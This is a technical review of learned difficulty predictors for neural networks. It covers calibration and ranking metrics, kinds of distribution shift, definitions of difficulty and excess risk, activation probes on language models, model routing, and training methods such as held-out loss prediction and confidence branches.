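# Learned difficulty predictors as a measure of neural network uncertainty under distribution shift

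## Background on uncertainty, calibration and distribution shift

A difficulty predictor estimates how likely a neural network, called the base model, is to be wrong on a given input. For example, the base model might name the animal species in photographs from camera traps, the heat- or motion-activated cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. For each photograph, the difficulty predictor outputs a number, such as 0.1 for a one-in-ten chance that the species is wrong. An ecologist could accept the labels with low numbers and check the others by hand. The predictor can be a separate network, an extra output layer (a "head") on the base model, or a probe, which is a small model trained on the base model's internal activations. ConfidNet, the design in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), takes the activations of a late layer in a trained image classifier and estimates the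 probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.

When the ecologist puts up new cameras, the light, viewing angle, vegetation and mix of animals all change. This is one of the tasks in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data. The task has 182 species and more than 200 cameras in the training set. A standard network had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new ones. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms, and gives rare species as much weight as common ones. *WILDS* split the cameras at random, so the new sites should be about as hard in themselves as the old ones, and most of the drop probably comes from their being unfamiliar. Research on this problem continues with *WildIng* (2026), which concerns classifiers that learn from camera traps in one region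 and then have to work in another.

More mistakes on images from the new cameras would be tolerable if the difficulty predictor's scores rose to match. But the predictor also learned from the old cameras, so nothing guarantees that a score of 0.1 still means one mistake in ten. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

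### Loss and the model's own confidence

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given the right answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is the error rate. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Another loss for yes-or-no questions is the squared loss, which is the square of the gap between the predicted probability of yes and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

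The last layer of a neural network classifier computes a score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. They provide an estimate of the classifier's uncertainty without extra computation. The usual summary of its confidence is the largest probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed as the baseline for detecting errors.

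A model's confidence implies an expected loss. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) uses this implied loss as the baseline that a trained loss predictor has to beat. If a model gives "yes" a probability of p, and "yes" is correct that often, the average squared loss is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, that is 0.09. But if "yes" is correct for only 60% of the inputs of this sort, the average loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, more than three times the implied loss. A difficulty predictor trained on recorded losses could in principle learn to predict 0.33.

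Some of that loss would remain however good the model became. A night photograph may show only two bright eyes, and then nobody could tell which of several species it is. Researchers call such randomness in the answer, given the input, aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats until it gets more pictures of them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the literature has used each word for several different mathematical quantities, and that the popular formula for separating the two is only an estimate, which can be far off when data are finite. One cannot tell from an output of 0.1 which kind of uncertainty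 is behind it, and whether "difficulty" should include both is a separate choice.

### Calibration and ranking

A predictor is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a system that detects disease from eye scans. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the retinas it gives an 80% chance of disease are diseased. A difficulty predictor is calibrated if the base model is wrong on one in ten of the inputs scored 0.1 and three in ten of those scored 0.3. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, since the base model is either right or wrong on any single input.

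The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of inputs in the bin) × |observed error rate in the bin − average predicted error rate in the bin|

ECE is easy to compute but has well-known faults. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors inside a bin can cancel. If half the inputs in a bin have a predicted rate of 0.12 and a true rate of 0.18, and the other half have the reverse, the bin contributes nothing to ECE. The result also depends on the number of bins. Better estimators can only partly help, because according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of squared ECE can have a finite-sample guarantee without assumptions about the data. *A comprehensive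 review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that ECE falls as the test set grows, even when calibration stays the same. In studies of distribution shift, the shifted test set is often the smaller one, so the model may look worse calibrated on it for that reason alone.

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without helping to decide which inputs to check. For example, a predictor that gives every input the overall error rate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't rank the inputs that the model gets wrong as more difficult than those it gets right. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher difficulty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC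 depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring all of them doesn't change it.

Two other common measures are the Brier score and the risk-coverage curve. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and ranking. The risk-coverage curve suits selective prediction, where a system answers only when the estimated difficulty is low enough and otherwise abstains or passes the input to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those. To draw the curve, one sorts the inputs from lowest to highest estimated difficulty and plots risk against coverage.

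A predictor's calibration and ranking can differ greatly in quality. Suppose the new cameras take 100 photographs by day and 100 by night. The predicted error rates are 0.1 by day and 0.3 by night, which were correct for the old cameras, but the true rates for the new ones are 0.2 and 0.6. The table compares these predictions with the true rates and with a constant prediction.

| Predicted error rate (day, night) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk at 50% coverage |
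|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.2, 0.6 (the true rates) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.4 (a constant) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first predictor ranks the two groups correctly but predicts half the true risk for each. Its AUROC equals that of the true rates. Neither reaches 1, because the model's errors within each group are random. The predictor's Brier score, however, is slightly worse than that of the constant predictor, which assigns the same risk to day and night photographs.

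The harm from miscalibration depends on how the predictor is used. An ecologist who has time to check half the photographs will still pick the night ones, because the predictor correctly ranks them as harder. But an ecologist who accepts labels with a predicted error rate below 0.15 will accept every daylight photograph, and 20% of those labels will be wrong. Doubling every predicted error rate would fix the predictor, but finding that factor requires labeling photographs from the new cameras.

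Real networks also show good ranking, though the measures need careful interpretation. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the largest softmax probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its average on the wrong answers was still 86% on MNIST and 66% on CIFAR-100. They take these averages as a sign that the values mislead, but the averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the MNIST classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of the digits, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier that good could give its few mistakes high probabilities. AUROC also makes a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. On MNIST the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of real errors among the flagged inputs averaged over thresholds, was only 48%. The probabilities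 for right and wrong answers can also overlap even when the AUROC is respectable. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), the first ConfidNet paper, shows considerable overlap for a small network on the ten-class set CIFAR-10, which motivated a trained predictor.

### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or appearance while the relation between input and answer stays the same. A typical example is photographing the same things with a new camera. The dataset ImageNet-ES, from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), consists of known images rephotographed with a real camera under different lighting and sensor settings. Such shifts can have a very large effect on accuracy. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*,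 photographed printed copies of 20 images with the same camera and lights, varying only the print size and zoom. With automatic exposure, the average accuracy of 12 classifier configurations was 54% for small prints in a wide view and 88% for large prints with the camera zoomed in. It was 28% for the same 20 images in an existing benchmark, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, though that benchmark used different equipment and lighting. The sample is small, but every set-up used the same images, so the differences come from the photography rather than the choice of images.

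The relation between input and answer can also change. A cough and a runny nose usually meant a cold in 2018. In 2020 the same symptoms could well mean Covid-19, and a network that receives only the symptoms cannot detect the change. Terminology varies. Valdenegro-Toro classifies a similar example as "label shift" and reserves "concept shift" for cases where the meaning of a label changes, as when "soda" and "pop" name the same drink in different regions. Data from new camera traps probably involve some change in the relation between input and answer as well as covariate shift. Where the mix of animals differs, a blurred shape that was nearly always a fox at the old sites may usually be something else at the new ones.

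A model may also receive a kind of input it has never seen. Rudner and Toner imagine a model that reads handwritten zip codes being given a page with a bug splattered across it. Softmax divides a total probability of one among the ten digits, with no option for "none of the above". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, the largest probability averaged 91%. Real digits still tended to score higher, and the largest probability separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%. Here too, the ranking of inputs by probability was much more reliable than the probabilities themselves.

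### Other sources of uncertainty estimates

Difficulty predictors compete with several older methods.

- **Output probabilities:** one takes the base model's own confidence as it stands, or rescales it to fit a set of labelled examples kept out of training.
- **Ensembles:** one trains several copies of the network, often five, from different random starting weights, and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty.
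- **Bayesian methods:** one replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions over it, which for modern networks is possible only by approximation.
- **Distance from the training data:** one measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples, and counts remote inputs as uncertain.

The four don't need a record of which inputs the base model got wrong, unless the rescaling uses one. A difficulty predictor learns directly from such a record.

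## What "difficulty" means for a predictor

Researchers use "difficulty" for at least four quantities: how hard an input is for people, how hard it is for a collection of models, how often a particular model succeeds on it, and that model's average loss on it. A predictor can estimate one of these well and another badly, so asking whether it is calibrated makes sense only for a specified quantity.

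### Four targets

Difficulty for people usually comes from item response theory (IRT), the statistics behind many standardized tests. IRT gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and fits these numbers to a large record of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a person one unit more able has a 73% chance. The model separates ability from difficulty, so a question doesn't look easy just because strong students took the test.

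Population difficulty uses models in place of people. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of a fixed set of language models that answer a question wrongly. If six out of eight models fail, the difficulty is 0.75. This measure doesn't correct for the models' ability, so adding two strong models would make every question they can solve look easier.

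A success rate is specific to one model and one way of getting answers from it. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) defines the success rate as the probability that a sampled answer is right, and estimates it by sampling many answers. A different procedure would give the predictor a different target. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60% of samples, a majority vote over five samples is right 68% of the time, and at least one of the five is right 99% of the time.

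Expected loss is the average loss of one fixed prediction over the answers that could turn out to be true. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, write it as

R(f, x) = E[ℓ(Y, f(x))], averaged over Y given x

where f is the base model, x the input, ℓ the loss and Y the true answer, which may vary even when x does not. For a success rate, the true answer stays fixed and the model's answer varies. For expected loss, it is the other way round. The two targets agree if a question has only one right answer, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and one averages the loss over the model's samples. The result is then one minus the success rate.

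### Excess risk

Even the best possible prediction for an input has some expected loss if the answer is partly random. Lahlou and colleagues call this unavoidable loss A(x), and define the excess risk of a model as the rest:

ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

Squared error shows what the two parts are. Let μ be the average true answer for input x, and σ² the variance of the answers around it. The error Y − f(x) is the sum of Y − μ, which is random, and μ − f(x), which is fixed. Squaring this sum produces a cross term that averages to zero, because Y − μ averages to zero. What remains is

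R(f, x) = σ² + (f(x) − μ)²

The first term is the noise variance, which no model can avoid. The second is the squared bias, which equals the excess risk. The earlier model, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6, has an expected squared loss of 0.33. Noise contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of this, and squared bias contributes (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.

For log loss, the unavoidable part is the entropy of the true probabilities, and the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) applies the same split to proper scoring rules in general, which are losses that a model minimizes on average by reporting the true probabilities.

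"Bias" here means the error of one trained network, whatever the cause. Lahlou and colleagues distinguish two causes. The network may have had too little data or training time, or its design and training procedure may be unable to produce the right function. Ensembles mostly detect the first. If five networks share a design flaw, they can all make the same mistake and so disagree little where their excess risk is large.

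### Four test cases

The definitions can give very different results for the same input. In the table, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. The base model gives heads a probability of 50%, and gives its answer a probability of 99% in the other three cases.

| Case | Error rate implied by the model's own confidence | Expected loss | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
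| A clear photo of a dog with the label "cat", where annotators mislabel 2% of such photos | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A contest problem that most people fail and the model always solves | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| A question that the model always answers wrongly | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The coin flip is uncertain, and its expected loss is as high as that of a hard question. But it isn't difficult in the sense of excess risk, since no amount of training would reduce that loss. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a realistic counterpart called LifeEval. A language model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probabilities, and the best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average.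 Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 48.4% and 54.5%. The best of them was wrong on 45.5% of guesses, but 43.2 of those percentage points were unavoidable.

Michael and colleagues define a question's "difficulty" as one minus the best achievable success rate. This is the unavoidable loss, which excess risk leaves out. The models' stated confidence followed difficulty only loosely. They were overconfident for guesses within one year, with an average confidence of 34.2% and a true success rate of 9.6%, and underconfident for guesses within 20 years, at 80.5% against 92.0%.

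The mislabeled photo is neither difficult nor uncertain, although its recorded loss is 1. A difficulty predictor that averages over many similar photos should learn the rate of 0.02, while one that memorizes its training examples will learn that this photo is very difficult. Population difficulty is especially sensitive to labeling mistakes. If eight good models all predict "dog", the photo gets the maximum difficulty of 1, so a very high value can mean that the label is wrong.

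The contest problem is difficult for people but neither difficult nor uncertain for the model.

Difficulty and uncertainty differ most dangerously on the question that the model always gets wrong. The question is as difficult as possible for the model, yet the model's confidence is high. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling more answers won't reveal the error, because they all agree. The variance of success between samples is s(1 − s), where s is the success rate, so it is zero both when the model is always right and when it is always wrong. If "uncertain" means lacking knowledge, as measured by excess risk, then the model is highly uncertain here, but only an outside record of its errors can show it.

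A single wrong answer isn't enough to put a question in this group. Bao and colleagues describe an algebra problem that Qwen3-8B got wrong in its original wording but solved in all seven of their rewordings.

### Separating noise from ignorance

Most datasets have one label per input, which is enough to estimate expected loss. Each label gives one loss, and a predictor trained on many of these losses can learn the average for inputs of a given kind. But single labels don't determine how much of that average is noise.

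In the earlier example, the model gives a 0.9 probability of "yes" to a set of inputs, of which 60% turn out to be "yes". If each input had a 60% chance of being "yes", the noise is 0.24 and the excess risk is 0.09. If instead 60% are clear cases of "yes" and 40% are clear cases of "no", and the model can't tell them apart, a perfect predictor would have no loss, so the whole 0.33 is excess risk. The labels look the same in both cases. A better model could help distinguish them, because if its expected loss on these inputs were 0.05, the noise could be at most 0.05. But failing to find a better model doesn't prove that the noise is high.

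*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) argues that no choice of training loss will solve this problem. Suppose a model outputs a distribution over probabilities, so that it can distinguish "certainly 50%" from "either 0% or 100%, equally likely". Training compares each output with a single label, and the chance that the label is "yes" is 50% in both cases. Any given output therefore has the same average loss in both cases, so the same output is best in both and no loss can reward the model for telling them apart.

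In one theorem, they go further and conclude that an honest report cannot even tie for the best score under any continuous loss that falls whenever the average reported probability of the observed label rises. As stated, this is too strong, because squared loss applied to the average of the reported probabilities meets the conditions, and honest reports do tie for best under it. The practical conclusion still holds, since this loss gives the two reports in the example the same score. Bengs and colleagues infer that a model can learn to represent its own ignorance only if it starts from a Bayesian prior, a set of assumptions made before seeing the data.

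The objection doesn't apply to predicting expected loss, which is an average that single labels determine. But it undermines the claim that a loss predictor trained on single labels measures the base model's epistemic uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues therefore subtract a separate estimate of the noise from the predicted loss. When they have no noise estimate, they treat expected loss as a conservative upper bound on excess risk.

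Repeated labels can provide such an estimate. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that assigns a 50% probability that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Suppose two doctors independently label each such scan. If all the scans are ambiguous, the doctors will disagree on half of them. If half of the scans clearly call for a cast and the others clearly don't, the doctors will never disagree. For squared loss, the noise is half the disagreement rate. Two labels for each of the "60% yes" inputs would disagree 48% of the time if every input were ambiguous, giving a noise of 0.24, and would never disagree if every input were clear.

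Ahdritz and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If a model reports the same mixture of probabilities for a group of inputs, and that mixture matches the real one across the group, then the model's noise estimate equals the group's true average noise. Two labels per input are enough for squared loss. This is compatible with the argument of Bengs and colleagues, which assumes one label per input. However, the guarantee covers only the average for a group of scans, and one scan in the group may be much clearer than another. Many outcomes, such as the course of a patient's illness, also happen only once, so they can't supply a second label. A second doctor's opinion is only a partial substitute, because two doctors who make the same mistake will agree, and the case will look free of noise.

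The models' own behavior is a poor substitute for repeated labels. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) studied sentence pairs for which many annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The annotators' disagreement correlated positively but fairly weakly with measures taken from models, including the share of models that missed the reference label and the average entropy of their output probabilities.

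### Human difficulty and model success in the same activations

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well probes can recover two of the four targets from a language model. They used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which come with IRT difficulties based on secondary-school students' results. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, along with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. To estimate success rates, they sampled 50 answers per problem from the Qwen models and five from GPT-OSS-20B. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, using 800 problems to train and select the probes and 2,975 to test them.

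The table gives Spearman rank correlations between predicted and actual values. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. For comparison, the table also includes a linear model whose only input is which words appear in the problem.

| Target and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
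| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model success rate, words only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted human difficulty (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But a good part of human difficulty can already be predicted from a problem's vocabulary. Beyond vocabulary alone, the activations raised the correlation by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the success rate.

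Some of the gap may also come from the targets. The IRT difficulties are estimated from large numbers of students, while a success rate based on five samples can take only six values. At the high setting, GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer was right on 84% of the AMC problems, so many success rates must have been at or near 1, leaving few differences in rank to predict. This could explain part of the fall from 0.58 to 0.40, but not the results for the Qwen models, where the correlation is still only 0.64 even though 50 samples give a much finer estimate.

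As the model reasoned longer, the correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high one. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer solutions to problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long solution is weak evidence that the problem is hard for the model.

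Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, had also found that a linear probe could recover human difficulty ratings of math problems. In case studies, they applied the probe to each word or word fragment. The points it scored as most difficult were often not those where the model's next-word probabilities were most spread out, so difficulty and uncertainty also differed within a single solution.

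#### Longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the majority answer out of five would be right. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from activations recorded beforehand. This is plausible, since more of what decides the outcome happens after those activations are recorded.

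But the size of the fall is uncertain. The average covers MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and AIME 2025 (a harder competition). On MATH, the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.848 to 0.855. On GSM8K, it fell from 0.767 to 0.680. About four fifths of the total drop came from AIME, where it fell from 0.731 to 0.375. AIME has only 30 problems, and the model solved 93.3% of them at the high setting, so the 0.375 figure depends on how the probe ranked two mistakes. The AMC problems, which are not in the average, provide better evidence. The AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 across nearly 3,000 of these problems.

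Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network raised the average at the high setting from 0.64 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still present in a more complicated form. This improvement also comes entirely from AIME, and the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one on MATH and GSM8K.

At the low setting, the probes transferred better from MATH to GSM8K than from GSM8K to MATH. A probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.71 on GSM8K, compared with 0.76 for a probe trained on GSM8K itself. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH.

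#### Choosing between models

A probe for one model's success can help to decide which model should receive a problem. Human difficulty is less useful for this, because it is the same whichever model one chooses. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Their router sends each problem to the option with the highest value of

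predicted probability of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the cost matters. On MATH, the router got 92.1% of problems right for $12.56. Using the high setting for everything got 92.0% right for $40.00, so the saving was about 70%. The medium setting is a tougher comparison, with 91.4% for $11.78. A router with perfect knowledge of which models would succeed could have reached 95.7% for about $6.40, which shows how much better predictions would be worth.

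On AIME 2025, the router matched the high setting's 93.3% accuracy at 37% lower cost, again on only 30 problems. Routing had no benefit on GSM8K, where the small Qwen model was as accurate as the router and slightly cheaper.

### Confidence signals and population difficulty

A predictor can also track difficulty for other models without being trained on any errors. Bao and colleagues tested this on 500 of the AMC problems and 500 from HARP, another set of competition problems. For each model they studied, they measured population difficulty as the error rate of the other seven models in a set of eight. Including the studied model would have counted its own mistakes toward the difficulty that its confidence is supposed to predict.

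They compared four signals in particular. Inconsistency is the share of answer pairs that don't match when the model answers seven rewordings of a problem. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to the original wording vary in meaning. The other two are solution length and the average entropy of the model's next-word probabilities. The table gives each signal's mean rank correlation with population difficulty, first over all problems and then over only those the studied model solved.

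| Signal | AMC, all | HARP, all | AMC, solved | HARP, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Solution length | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Next-word entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The first three signals contain information about which problems are hard for other models, even among problems that the studied model gets right. This helps in finding hard problems for a benchmark, but it causes false alarms when predicting the model's own errors, because the signal can be high on a problem that the model solves and other models would fail. Inconsistency also correlated with population difficulty in reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge, though more weakly, at 0.24 to 0.48.

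Population difficulty is itself a rough target. Its correlation with human difficulty was 0.54 on the AMC problems and 0.35 on HARP. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. So on HARP, a signal could disagree with one group's ranking and still be about as good a guide to difficulty as the other group's errors.

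## How difficulty predictors are trained

Most difficulty predictors learn from a record of the base model's mistakes. The most direct way to make that record is to run the trained base model on labeled data it didn't train on. Other methods train the predictor and the base model at the same time, or replace the recorded loss with a target that is easier to learn.

### The held-out recipe

1. Split the labeled data into three parts. Train the base model on the largest part and then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
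2. Run the frozen model on the second part and record its loss on each example.
3. Train a second network to predict these losses from the examples, from the base model's activations, or from both.
4. Use the third part to check the predictions and to choose a threshold for rejecting inputs.

In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), Scholz, Hauer and colleagues applied this method to photographs of German traffic signs and to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They held back 20% of the training data for the signs and 17% for the clothes. Their predictor is a separate network that receives only the image, so it also works when the base model's activations are inaccessible. It predicts whether the loss will exceed a threshold, rather than the loss itself.

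The clothing classifier mislabeled 1,196 of the 10,000 test images. With a loss threshold of 0.1, the predictor rejected 3,709 images, leaving 208 mistakes among the other 6,291. The error rate fell from 12.0% to 3.3%, but the classifier had labeled 2,721 of the rejected images correctly.

#### Why squared error leads to the expected loss

Suppose that the predictor has no way to distinguish 100 night photographs from each other, and that the base model mislabeled 30 of them. The predictor has to give all of them the same number g. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the predictor's average squared error is

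0.3(1 − g)² + 0.7g² = 0.21 + (g − 0.3)²

The average squared error is lowest at g = 0.3, the error rate. For any loss, this error splits into a variance and a squared bias, as it did for the base model's own predictions. Only the bias depends on g, and it is zero when g equals the average loss, so the error is lowest there.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no targets, also has this property. In the example, it is lowest at g = 0.3, like squared error. Average absolute error lacks the property because it equals 0.3 + 0.4g, which is lowest at g = 0. A predictor trained on it would therefore output 0 for these photographs, which means no risk of error.

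The average is always over inputs that the predictor treats alike. A predictor that could also measure blur might learn that the base model mislabels 60% of the blurred night photographs and 10% of the sharp ones. Both predictors would be calibrated on this data, but the one that measures blur would rank the photographs by difficulty more accurately.

#### Why the base model's training data won't do

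A network usually makes far fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data. One of the networks in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* was right on 95.6% of its CIFAR-100 training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. A difficulty predictor that learned the training error rate perfectly would predict mistakes on 4.4% of images, but the error rate on held-out images was 34.0%, almost eight times as high.

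Lahlou and colleagues describe the same effect for a single example. The base model may have a large error on the example at first, but the error usually shrinks greatly once the model is trained on it. The loss recorded afterwards mostly measures how well the model has fitted that example, and is a poor guide to how it would do on a similar new one.

### One photograph from training to use

A held-out night photograph shows a fox. The frozen base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "badger", 0.2 to "fox", and 0.1 to all other species combined. Its top answer is wrong, so the recorded loss is 1.

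Partway through training, the difficulty predictor outputs 0.25 for a photograph that the base model mislabeled. The target is 1, so the squared error is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (0.25 − 1) = −1.5, so the next update raises the output. For a similar photograph that the base model labeled correctly, the target is 0. The slope is then 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the update lowers the output. If the base model is wrong on 40% of such photographs, the increases and decreases cancel out on average when the output reaches 0.4.

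Later, the ecologist gets a new, unlabeled night photograph. The base model again labels it "badger" with a probability of 0.7, which implies an error rate of 0.3, but the difficulty predictor outputs 0.4. If the ecologist accepts only labels with a predicted error rate below 0.15, this photograph goes to a person.

### Training the two networks together

Several early methods trained the predictor and the base model at the same time. These methods were meant to improve the base model or choose its training data, as well as predict its mistakes.

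#### Hardness scores as weights

In 2018, Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Towards Realistic Predictors*, paired an image classifier with a "hardness prediction network", or HP-Net. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of an image, and s the HP-Net's hardness score, between 0 and 1. The two networks have these losses, summed over the training images:

Classifier: −s log p

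HP-Net: −[p log(1 − s) + (1 − p) log s]

The HP-Net's loss for an image is lowest when its difficulty score s equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct species. For the fox photograph, p is 0.2, so the best score is 0.8. The classifier's loss then gives this photograph a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.01 for a photograph whose correct species has a probability of 0.99. As the classifier improves on the hard images, their scores fall. Wang and Vasconcelos had trouble getting the networks to converge when optimizing both losses at once, so they froze each network in turn while updating the other.

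A test of the method on MIT67, a set of indoor scenes, rejected the images with the highest difficulty scores. At the lowest nonzero threshold setting, which rejected 5% of the training images, the HP-Net version was 75.4% accurate on the test images it kept, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary classifier that rejected images by its own confidence. The advantage shrank to 0.1 points at the 20% setting, and at 25% the ordinary classifier was 0.1 points ahead. The comparison is a little uneven because each threshold was set to reject a fixed share of the training images, so the two methods may have rejected different shares of the test images.

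The classifier's accuracy on all the MIT67 test images was 67.6% when it shared its convolutional layers with the HP-Net and 72.3% when the layers were separate. Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that classifying images and predicting difficulty need fundamentally different features. But these figures measure only the classifier's accuracy, so they show that training shared layers for both tasks can harm classification, without showing how it affects the hardness scores. A predictor that uses a frozen classifier's features as input can't harm the classifier, and later methods of this kind predicted errors quite well.

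#### Hints at a price

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) compares its method to an exam in which students can get hints for a small penalty. A student who does well on the exam will use hints mainly on questions they would otherwise get wrong, so the number of hints they use reveals their confidence.

The network has an extra branch that outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the method mixes the network's probabilities with the correct answer:

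adjusted probability of the correct class = c × p + (1 − c)

At c = 1 there is no hint, and at c = 0 the network receives the whole answer. The loss is

−log(adjusted probability) − λ log c

where λ is the price of hints. Low confidence reduces the first term and increases the second.

One can work out the best c for a single example by setting the slope of this loss to zero. If p is above 1/(1 + λ), a hint costs more than it saves, and the best c is 1. Otherwise it is

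c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p))

For the fox photograph, where p = 0.2, the best c is 0.11 with a penalty weight of 0.1, 0.42 with a weight of 0.5, and 0.63 with a weight of 1. The best c depends on the penalty weight as well as on p, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of being right.

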